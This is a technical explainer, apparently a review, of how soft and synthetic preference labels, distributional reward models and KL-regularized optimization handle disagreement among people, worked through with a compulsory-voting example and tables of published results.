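(2q − 1) × (1 − p((2q − 1)m))

The factor 2q − 1 is 0.96 for a label of 0.98, 0.2 for a label of 0.6 and zero for an even split. The equivalent update size for conservative DPO is q − p(m). The table gives both at three margins. A negative number means the update reduces the margin.

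| Margin so far | Conservative DPO, label 0.98 | Conservative DPO, label 0.6 | Geometric DPO, label 0.98 | Geometric DPO, label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 3.89 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The two methods start with identical updates. Conservative DPO stops at a margin of 0.41 on the 60% pair and would push a larger margin back down. Geometric DPO keeps increasing the margin, and by 3.89 it pushes the 60% pair harder than the 98% pair. With long enough training on these two pairs alone, the contested one would end up with the larger margin. In practice, training stops well before then and other pairs affect the same network, so geometric DPO mostly reduces the influence of pairs with middling labels and doesn't record how people split.

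The paper tested these methods with labels from Google's PaLM 2-L. On the original versions of three popular datasets, most of the model's probabilities were between 0.95 and 1, so the soft labels were close to hard ones. The researchers therefore built new pairs with a wider range of probabilities, including a set about planning everyday activities. On that set, they compared each trained policy's answers with GPT-4's. Plain DPO won 66% of the comparisons, conservative DPO 36% and geometric DPO 72%.

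Conservative DPO did worst even though it was the best of the three, on average, at predicting which of two responses the labeling model would prefer. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text, because a policy can reproduce the preferences in its data and still put its highest probability on a mediocre answer. Another factor is that PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the final comparisons, so a method that moves the policy further toward the responses it prefers should win more often, whether or not people agree.

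*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* introduces a soft label as an estimate that could come from voting among people, but leaves the use of real human votes to future work. Zhai and colleagues define the strength of a preference as the share of people who hold it, but measure it with the probabilities a model gives to "A" and "B" when judging its own responses. In both papers, the mathematics describes agreement among people, while the data describe the labeler's certainty.

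*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) shows that the substitution is still in use. A small model labels pairs of responses, and a larger model then trains on them, with each pair weighted by the small model's confidence. The weight changes how quickly the margin between two responses grows but not its limit, so a label that only names the preferred response still sets no finite limit on the margin. If the small model is confident about a contested question, that question counts for more in training than one about which it is less confident.

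#### A margin term from synthetic votes

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, combine human verdicts with synthetic ones. They keep the recorded human winner and sample ten verdicts on each pair from Llama-3-70B, an open model made by Meta. The distance of the vote from an even split gives a number t, which is 1 for a 10–0 vote, 0.2 for 6–4 and 0 for 5–5. The loss becomes

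−log p(m − t)

where m is the margin of the human winner. The reward model now needs a margin of 1 on a unanimous pair to get the same loss that it would get on a 5–5 pair with a margin of zero. The more unanimous the synthetic votes, the wider the gap that the loss requires.

The term never makes a margin smaller than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would. Suppose the human verdicts on BOTH and FOR split 60 to 40. The best-fitting margin rises from 0.41 to 0.45 if the synthetic votes also split 6 to 4, and to 0.73 if they are unanimous. The simulated annotator in the voting example is unanimous in about 82% of groups of ten, so most of the time the term would nearly double the margin on a contested pair. The effect is the same whichever side the synthetic votes favor. Ten synthetic votes for FOR would widen the margin for BOTH, because the human verdicts set the direction.

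The experiment nonetheless found an improvement. Padmakumar and colleagues took 150 test pairs, 25 from each of six datasets, and three annotators classified them as having prompts with several good answers (106 pairs) or a single correct one (44 pairs). For each pair, the annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers averaged the three estimates and compared the averages with the predictions of a publicly released reward model and of a model trained on the same data with the new term.

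| Test pairs | Correlation, released model | Correlation, with the term | Average error, released model | Average error, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several good answers (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |

The average error is the gap between the predicted and estimated shares, so on questions with several good answers the predictions went from about 26 points off to 23. This result is more relevant than the correlation because it depends on the size of the predicted preference. The term probably helps by focusing more of the training on pairs with a clear preference in the synthetic votes, which separates them from the rest.

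The gain is small for a test of 106 pairs. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, although comparing two models on the same pairs removes some of the noise. The new model did clearly better on two sets of 25 pairs and slightly worse on two others. Some of the difference may also come from tuning, because the researchers chose the new model's learning rate by testing several values, while the released model was trained separately. Three people's guesses about what ten people would choose are also not an actual vote. Padmakumar and colleagues say that evidence is mixed on whether language models capture the variety of human preferences, and present the method as a stopgap for when new human data is too expensive.

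### The repairs on the voting example

Suppose the simulated annotator gives two pairs a probability of 98%. One is FOR over BOTH, which 40% of people support. The other is the boiling-point question, where 98% of people prefer the correct answer. Suppose too that a developer fits a single temperature on a dataset made up equally of pairs like these. On average 69% of people agree with the annotator, so the best temperature turns 98% into 69% everywhere. Each repair then gives these margins:

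| Source of the label | FOR over BOTH | 100°C over 90°C |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | −0.41 | 3.89 |
| Annotator's probability | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Annotator's verdict, smoothed by 10% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Probability with one fitted temperature | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability clamped to 40–60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Clamping gives FOR a margin of 0.41 over BOTH. The true human margin is the same size but favors BOTH. A wrong margin of 0.41 does less damage than one of 3.89, and that reduction may be much of what Anthropic's clamp achieved. But clamping also shrinks the margin on the settled question by the same amount, so the reward for giving the right boiling point is no greater than the reward for taking one side on compulsory voting.

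With the fitted temperature, the judge predicts 69% on every pair. On average, 69% of people agree, so the expected calibration error on this dataset is zero, even though the prediction is 29 points off on each of the two pairs. Expected calibration error averages over all the pairs with the same prediction, so it can't detect a judge that gives the same number to settled and contested questions.

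No formula that uses only the annotator's probability can fix this, because that probability is 98% for both pairs. A fix needs another input that differs between the pairs, such as the text of the question or votes from people.

### How model probabilities compare with people's choices

The numbers in the voting example are invented, but the probabilities of real judges can also be far off. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a model judge compared pairs of chatbot responses. The judge's token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.27, which fell to 0.12 when the judge instead stated the probability that one response was better. A stored quality score for each response decided the winner, so these errors measure how well the judge's confidence matched those scores, not how well it matched shares of human votes.

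Model judgments contain some information about how people divide. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two annotators agreed only 56% of the time, as they would if annotators split about 67 to 33 on every pair of arguments. The model matched the majority on 72% of pairs, and its choices had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. The model therefore tends to choose the side with more support, but these results don't show that it is less certain when support is weaker, because a judge that always named the majority's choice with complete confidence would also produce a strong correlation.

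A useful way to judge a model-derived label is to count how many randomly chosen people it would take to estimate the agreement share as accurately. For BOTH over FOR, one person's verdict has a mean squared error of 0.24, and the average of four verdicts has an error of 0.06. The simulated annotator's estimate is 58 points off, a squared error of 0.34, so one random person's verdict would be more accurate on average.

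### Training judges to predict vote shares

Li and colleagues trained judges to read a pair of responses and predict what share of people would prefer each one. Unlike temperature scaling, this could in principle teach a judge to predict 60% agreement on a contested question and 98% on a settled one. They developed a version of the method for each of two kinds of data.

The supervised version needs several votes on each pair. Li and colleagues used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, wrote the share into a model answer, and fine-tuned the judge to reproduce it. The other version needs only one verdict per pair, and used 50,000 prompts. The judge states a probability s that the second response is better and receives a reward based on the Brier score,

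1 − (s − y)²

where y is 1 if the verdict favors the second response and 0 if it does not. If 60% of people prefer the second response, a judge that says 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while one that says 0.98 earns 0.62. Stating the true share always earns the most, so the judge can learn shares from single verdicts if the verdicts come from different people.

They measured the mean squared error between the judge's stated share and the share in ten votes on each of 1,000 new pairs.

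| Judge | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Training with the Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier version did best on both models. Its typical error was 28 percentage points for Gemma, down from 34, and 30 for Qwen, down from 42. Some of the remaining error is noise in the targets, because the vote share from ten votes on a pair that splits 60 to 40 has a variance of 0.024. Supervised training did no better than temperature scaling on Gemma and only slightly better on Qwen. For Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the Brier version, 0.083 against 0.088, although the Brier version was closer to the vote shares on individual pairs.

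Both versions used 50,000 votes in total. Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, collecting one verdict on each of many prompts works better than collecting ten on each of fewer prompts, and they attribute this to the greater variety of prompts. Their comparison changed both the data and the training method, so it can't show how much each contributed. The Brier version also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. Qwen favored the same response in both orders 90% of the time, up from 65% when its preferences were read from token probabilities without training.

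All the votes for both training and testing came from the panel of Gemini personas, not people. The judges learned to predict how that panel would split, so where it was unanimous and people would disagree, the judges could be wrongly certain too. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs, each labeled by three human experts. Gemma with the Brier reward matched the majority on 73% of them, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But this test counted only the majority's choice, so it didn't check whether the judges' predicted shares matched how people split.

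The Brier method would work the same way with human verdicts, and most human preference data already has one verdict per pair. The annotators would need to be a reasonable sample of the people whose agreement the developer wants to predict. Only the test set would need many votes per pair, as the Infinity-Chat pairs have. A judge that did well on that set could supply soft labels for pairs nobody has voted on, and the developer could use its mean squared error on the test pairs to work out how many human votes each label was equivalent to.

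## Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

A judge trained on vote shares can predict how people would split on a pair of responses, but developers usually train a policy on the score of one response at a time. A single score cannot show disagreement. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, meant to represent the scores that different people would give it. For example, FOR might get high scores from some people and low ones from others, while BOTH gets middling scores from nearly everyone.

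### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. Their mean-and-variance model predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and assumes that people's scores follow a bell curve. If the scores of A and B vary independently, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, and the probability that A wins is the part of that curve above zero:

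P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The fraction divides the gap between the averages by the combined spread. Training minimizes −log P(winner beats loser), as it does for a Bradley–Terry model, but adjusts the spreads as well as the averages.

Their categorical model replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. To find the probability that A beats B, it multiplies the two probabilities for every pairing of a score for A with a score for B, then adds up the products where A scores higher, plus half of those where the scores are equal. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded winner. Unlike a curve with a single peak, ten separate probabilities can describe a response that half the people love and half hate.

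To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the explained variance:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average predicted variance)

If the model predicts no spread, r² is 1, meaning that the text of a response fully determines its score. The more the scores depend on information the model isn't given, the lower r² is.

The first test of the method used an artificial problem in which each response is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values the response at a. Above 0.8, half the people value it at 2a and the other half at zero, so the average is still a. The distributional models correctly predicted a large spread only above 0.8.

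### A test with two competing objectives

The larger test used a version of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, that GPT-3.5 had partly relabeled to hide which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and the mixture, and computed the explained variance.

| Training labels | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
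|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models explained less of the variance when the data mixed the two standards, although the data did not record which standard produced which label. The level of r² is harder to interpret, because the two models differ by about 0.25 on the same helpfulness labels. It also depends on more than the models' predictions, since adding ten points to every score on one prompt changes no predicted probability but raises the variance of the averages and therefore r². The r² values are best used to compare models trained in the same way.

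Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the predicted spread to choose between responses, ranking them by the 0.01 quantile instead of the average. This is the score that 99% of the predicted distribution exceeds. For a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, it is about μ − 2.33σ. A response with an average of 2 and a spread of 2 gets −2.65, so it ranks below one with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5, which gets −0.16. They tested the rule on 187 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response.

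| Model trained on both kinds of label | Scores the unsafe response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the low quantile. When responses were ranked by average predicted score, both distributional models favored the unsafe response more often than the single-score model did. With 187 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the fall from 25% to 13% is clear, but the fall from 25% to 20% could be chance.

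Caution worked here because the responses on which the two standards conflicted were also the dangerous ones. The gain is small where that link is missing. *Diffusion Reward Models* used a milder version of the rule, μ − 0.4σ, to choose the best of several answers on two general benchmarks, and the scores improved by less than 0.4 points.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

A comparison between two responses gives the mean-and-variance model only one number to fit, the gap between their averages divided by their combined spread. If 60% of people prefer BOTH to FOR, that ratio must be 0.25, and many combinations of averages and spreads produce it. Here are three for the compulsory-voting example. In each, exactly 60% of people prefer BOTH to FOR, exactly 60% prefer BOTH to AGAINST, and people split evenly between FOR and AGAINST.

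| Assumption | FOR and AGAINST: average, spread | BOTH: average, spread | Low quantile of FOR | Low quantile of BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | 0, 1 | 0.36, 1 | −2.33 | −1.97 |
| People divided over FOR and AGAINST | 0, 2 | 0.52, 0.5 | −4.65 | −0.64 |
| People divided over BOTH | 0, 0.5 | 0.52, 2 | −1.16 | −4.13 |

The low-quantile rule picks BOTH under the first two assumptions and rejects it under the third, but the comparisons cannot show which assumption is right. More responses per prompt would narrow the possibilities, but many preference datasets have just one pair per prompt. A trained network still produces an answer, which depends partly on what it learned from other prompts and partly on its initial weights.

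Fang and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can fully resolve the ambiguity, because multiplying every average and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. In their experiments, a mean-and-variance model trained on human vote shares did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model. Its averages and spreads also remained strongly correlated, which suggests that the spreads added little information.

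Their repair gives the model a fixed scale. Each response gets two extra labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, the only bell curve that fits has an average of 0 and a spread of about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0 but the spread is about 4. Two thresholds are enough to determine the average and spread for every response.

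In practice, Fang and colleagues derived both labels for each response from a single score, given by an existing reward model or a DeepSeek judge, rather than from groups of people. The labels therefore cannot show people disagreeing about a response, and the fitted spread probably reflects how hard the judge's score is to predict. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, which has designated right answers, compared with 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preference votes, it scored 58.2%, compared with 57.7% for the mean-and-variance model and 59.3% for Bradley–Terry.

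### Telling divided pairs from agreed ones

Human annotators can also set the scale of the scores by saying how strongly they prefer a response. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on such labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In their model, a person's label depends on the difference between the scores they would give the two responses. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training fits the predicted proportions of these labels to the annotators' actual proportions. The model also allows a person's two scores to be correlated, since someone who likes one of two similar responses will usually like the other.

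A worked example shows why the strength of preference matters. Take two pairs on which the score difference favors A for 60% of people, with a combined spread of 1 on one pair and 5 on the other:

| Label | Spread of 1 | Spread of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 11% | 48% |
| Tie | 37% | 8% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 29% |

The graded labels distinguish a pair that hardly anyone cares about from one that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. A plain comparison would record about the same result for both.

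For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicts the proportion of people giving each rating from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is large only if both ratings are likely.

They used AUROC to measure how well each model could pick out the pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in both directions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen pair from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. For single-score models, they treated a small margin between the two scores as the sign of disagreement. Accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicts correctly.

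| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every annotator's label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
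| Classifier over ratings | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry results fall slightly below chance, which fits the earlier finding that such models give divided pairs margins about as large as agreed ones. The model trained only on winners uses the loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues. It detected some disagreement but lost most of its accuracy. Neither their own test nor that of Fang and colleagues showed this drop, so it may come from details of the training. Graded labels restored the accuracy and improved detection.

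With 500 test pairs, perhaps 55 to 75 of them strongly divided, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The best models are therefore clearly better than chance, but the order among the distributional models is uncertain, and an AUROC of 0.648 is still far from a perfect score of 1.

*Diffusion Reward Models* describes a more flexible predictor. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives scores that can form any pattern, including several separate clusters. The researchers compared these scores with repeated human ratings of helpfulness from HelpSteer2. Probability had to move an average of 0.80 rating points to turn the predicted distribution into the human one, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution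 for every response. For ratings of correctness, the method beat this baseline on the same measure but did slightly worse on two others.

Predictions with separate clusters were more common where people disagreed. They made up 37.6% of predictions when the human ratings of a response differed by at most one point, 55.5% when they differed by two or more, and 63.2% when the response had both low and high ratings. The predicted shape therefore carries information about disagreement, but predictions were often divided even when people roughly agreed.

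### Sets of reward functions that match the vote

A developer can also represent disagreement with several complete reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking of the responses. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the fraction of functions that score A higher equals the fraction of people who prefer A. The functions can have different weights. If the average squared gap between the two fractions is at most ε, the set is ε-calibrated.

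Four functions do this exactly for the voting example. Two have weight 0.4 each, and one ranks the responses FOR, BOTH, AGAINST while the other ranks them in reverse. The other two have weight 0.1 each, and they rank BOTH first but differ on which response comes second. This set matches the population, but pairwise calibration does not require that.

Four functions are always enough for three responses, and m(m − 1)/2 + 1 are enough for m responses to one prompt. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect set unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares.

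A small set of reward functions can approximate the population's preferences. If k people are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally, the share of them who prefer A has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers A. This variance is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw has an error no larger than that. A typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01) needs at most 25 functions, and 5 points needs at most 100, however many people or prompts there are.

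Two further theorems guarantee less than they first appear to. One caps the total weight on outliers at 1/(β − 1). An outlier is a function that disagrees with a randomly chosen person more than β times as often as the best possible function does, plus an allowance for calibration error. On MultiPref, the majority option gets 63% of the votes on average, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. No function can disagree more than 100% of the time, so outliers can exist only if β is below 2.7, and the theorem then allows them more than half the weight. The theorem is more informative where people mostly agree.

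The other theorem bounds the difference between a set's calibration error on the training pairs and its error on new ones. The bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but it increases with the number of functions and the flexibility of each. For eight functions that each compute a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B's internal representation, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 would take more than ten billion pairs, while the largest dataset in the paper has 263,256. The theorem establishes that training on vote shares has the right objective, but experiments have to show how well it works.

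Halpern and colleagues built their sets one model at a time. They trained the first reward model on the vote shares, trained the next on the error that remained, readjusted the weights, and repeated this until they had eight models. On held-out prompts from four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six. When the models in each set ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, their rankings differed substantially.

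Their benchmark for a single reward function is easy to beat, though. It treats the function as an all-or-nothing vote, so on a pair that splits people 60 to 40, the function predicts 100% for the majority and has a squared error of 0.16. Predicting 50% gives an error of 0.01, and it beats the benchmark on any pair where fewer than 75% of people agree. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels could predict 60% directly, but the experiments do not compare the sets with such a model.

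### Ensembles trained on the same labels

A pairwise calibrated set resembles a reward ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels with different random starting points or different subsets of the data. Unlike disagreement within a calibrated set, disagreement within an ensemble shows where the data were too few or too unlike the test case to settle the answer, and it shrinks as the data grow. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same distinction for their method, whose predicted spread would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

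Suppose ten Bradley–Terry models each learn from a separate sample of 10,000 human comparisons of BOTH and FOR. Their margins will average 0.41 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so all ten will favor BOTH, although 40% of people prefer FOR. With 10,000 synthetic comparisons each, the margins will average 3.89 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and all ten will favor FOR. The models agree in both cases because 10,000 comparisons are enough to estimate the margin precisely, whether or not people agree.

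Developers can still use an ensemble to detect unfamiliar kinds of response, but not to detect that a question is contested when its labels are plentiful and consistent.

### What near-unanimous synthetic labels teach

All these methods learn disagreement from variation in the labels, so consistent synthetic labels should lead them to predict that people agree. This is a deduction from how the methods work, and the experiments above do not test it directly.

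If the simulated annotator picks FOR over BOTH 98% of the time, the mean-and-variance model fits the labels when FOR's average score is higher than BOTH's by 2.05 times their combined spread. For the human labels, BOTH's average is higher, by 0.25 times the combined spread. A gap of 2.05 with a spread of 1 fits the synthetic labels, and so does a gap of 0.2 with a spread of 0.1, so the model can fit them with almost no spread. The explained variance, r², depends on the ratio of gap to spread but not on the scale. If the two responses in each pair have equal spreads and the averages vary only within pairs, r² is 0.68 for labels that agree 98% of the time and 0.03 for labels that agree 60% of the time. A developer who used r² to look for hidden context would conclude that the synthetic dataset had much less of it.

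Unanimous labels would push the ratio toward infinity, as they do a Bradley–Terry margin, and training settings then determine where it stops. Zhang and colleagues add 0.1 to every predicted standard deviation to keep training stable, and Siththaranjan and colleagues give their categorical model a small bonus for spreading its probabilities across the ten scores. Because of these settings, a model trained on unanimous labels would still predict some spread, but that spread would not measure disagreement among people.

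The low-quantile rule would not fix the voting example either. If the spreads are small or roughly equal, the rule ranks the responses in the same order as their averages, with FOR first. A classifier over ratings has the same problem when one simulated annotator gives a response a 4 every time, because the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5 both go to zero and the response looks uncontroversial.

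A pairwise calibrated set of reward functions would match the simulated annotator instead of the population. With eight equally weighted functions, the closest match to 98% is for all eight to prefer FOR. In PersonalLLM, one of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, the ten "annotators" for each pair are scores produced by models, so a set calibrated to it reproduces the differences among those models, regardless of what people think.

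*Diffusion Reward Models* contains one small piece of more direct evidence. For a single prompt and response, the researchers collected 100 scores from their model and 100 from DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring. Their model's scores formed several separate clusters, while the judge's stayed in one narrow peak. A dataset labeled by that judge would have shown little disagreement about this response. But the researchers chose this example as an illustration, and the comparison includes no human ratings of the response.

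Synthetic labels can reflect disagreement if something makes them vary. In the HH-RLHF test, the distributional models detected the conflict between the two standards even though GPT-3.5 had supplied many of the labels. Labels can also vary by accident. If a simulated annotator favors FOR on one wording of a question and AGAINST on a very similar one, a network that cannot tell the wordings apart will be trained on mixed labels and predict a wide spread. That spread would measure how unpredictable the annotator is, which may or may not match how divided people are.

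A more promising approach would be to learn the spread of opinion from people and use synthetic labels for the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to recognize divided pairs is cheaper than collecting several annotations for every pair. A developer could run such a model over a synthetic dataset and send the pairs it flags to human annotators. At the accuracy reached so far, though, the model would miss most divided pairs. If the divisiveness scores of strongly divided pairs and other pairs follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.648 that flags 10% of the other pairs will catch only about 23% of the strongly divided ones.

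## What optimization does with a large margin

Reward scores affect users mostly through the policy that developers train on those scores. How far training shifts the policy toward a higher-scoring response depends on the reward margin and the KL weight β.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write s(y) for the starting model's probability of giving response y, and π(y) for the policy's. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from s. The policy that does this best is

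π*(y) = s(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of s(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Xiao and colleagues give a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/s(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity to maximize into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

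The policy's odds of giving response A over response B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(m/β), where m is the reward margin of A over B. Because e^m is the odds in the labels, the multiplier is the label odds raised to the power 1/β. If the labels favor BOTH over FOR by 3 to 2, the multiplier is 1.5 when β is 1 and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when β is 0.1.

Suppose the starting model in the compulsory-voting example gives FOR, BOTH and AGAINST equally often. The best policies are:

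| Source of the labels | KL weight β | FOR | BOTH | AGAINST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| People | 0.1 | 1.7% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Simulated annotator | 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| Simulated annotator | 0.1 | practically 100% | about 1 in 80 quadrillion | practically 0% |

In the second row, the reward model correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer BOTH to each rival, but strong optimization exaggerates this preference, and the policy gives BOTH almost every time. In the last two rows, false consensus also changes which answer wins.

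Only the ratio of margin to β matters, so inflating the margins has the same effect as weakening the penalty. A synthetic margin of 3.89 with β at 1 moves the policy about as far as a human margin of 0.41 with β at 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training aims to raise the label odds to a power between 10 and 100.

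A balanced starting model gives a little protection. If it answers the voting question with BOTH 90% of the time and with each one-sided answer 5% of the time, optimizing for the synthetic rewards with β at 1 still raises FOR from 5% to 73%. BOTH stays the most common answer only if β is above about 1.35, which is well outside the usual range.

These figures describe the policy that training aims for. Real training stops before reaching it, and a network that learns from many prompts at once can't set the probabilities for each prompt separately. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the target stays the same.

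### Preference collapse with an accurate reward

Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can become one-sided even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority preference almost disappears from the policy. Many other explanations attribute one-sidedness to the reward model, either because one score can't express varied preferences or because the reward model overfits limited data.

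Strong optimization can make a policy heavily favor one response even when the reward model is accurate. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, the reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a policy trained with no penalty will give the first every time. According to the formula, a penalty with β at 0.01 lowers that to 98%.

The rest concerns the starting model, whose odds carry over into the trained policy as a multiplier. Suppose people prefer BOTH to FOR by 60 to 40, but the starting model gives FOR 99 times as often as BOTH. With β at 1, the trained policy still gives FOR 66 times as often. A β of about 0.08 would produce the right 60–40 split for this pair, but a pair with different starting odds would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family does not fix the problem.

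They found such lopsided starting odds in practice when they generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the starting model, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. For most prompts, one response had nearly all of the relative probability. The reward model's implied preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, since a text's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks with each one. If so, a lopsided pair may reflect only a difference in length, not the starting model's leaning toward one opinion.

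#### Matching the reward model

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, the entropy of the policy, which is the average of −log π(y). Entropy is zero when the policy always gives the same response and rises as it spreads its probability. The best policy is then

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / (sum of e^(r) over all responses)

The starting model no longer affects the policy, whose odds between any two responses equal the odds the reward model implies. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. They prove that, among regularizers that depend only on the prompt and the policy's own probability for a response, this regularizer is the only one that achieves it, apart from added terms that don't change the optimum. In the voting example with human labels, the resulting probabilities are 28.6%, 42.9% and 28.6%, as in the first row of the table.

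But those probabilities differ from the shares of people who like each answer best. The policy answers BOTH 42.9% of the time, though it is the first choice of only 20% of people. Matching reproduces the pairwise odds of 3 to 2. Inferring first choices from those odds requires a further assumption, the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, and the population in the example does not satisfy it.

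The method also treats each wording of an opinion as a separate text, so an opinion with more good wordings gets more weight. If FOR could be worded in four equally good ways and the other two answers in only one way each, a policy that matched the human scores would argue for compulsory voting 62% of the time.

The method produced poor text when applied directly to language models. Perplexity, a measure of fluency, is low when each token is predictable from the ones before it. The matching version of OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. One response from the Llama model repeated the word "thank" dozens of times. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and a reward model's scores for them are unreliable. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty for text whose probability under the starting model is below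 a threshold, and used the entropy bonus only for text above it.

They tested this version on Anthropic's public dataset. For each prompt they generated two responses and measured the KL divergence between the policy's odds for the pair and the odds the reward model implied, which is zero for a perfect match. The table gives the average divergence for ordinary RLHF and for matching at the best of three thresholds.

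| Model | β | Ordinary RLHF | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The headline improvements, 29% for Llama (2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT (1.16 to 0.68), come from different values of β. At the other value, the gains are 13% for Llama and 24% for OPT. Matching did better at every threshold tested, but a good deal of mismatch remains. A divergence of 2.23 results when a policy puts nearly all its weight on a response that the reward model gives an 11% chance of winning. At 1.57, that chance is 21%.

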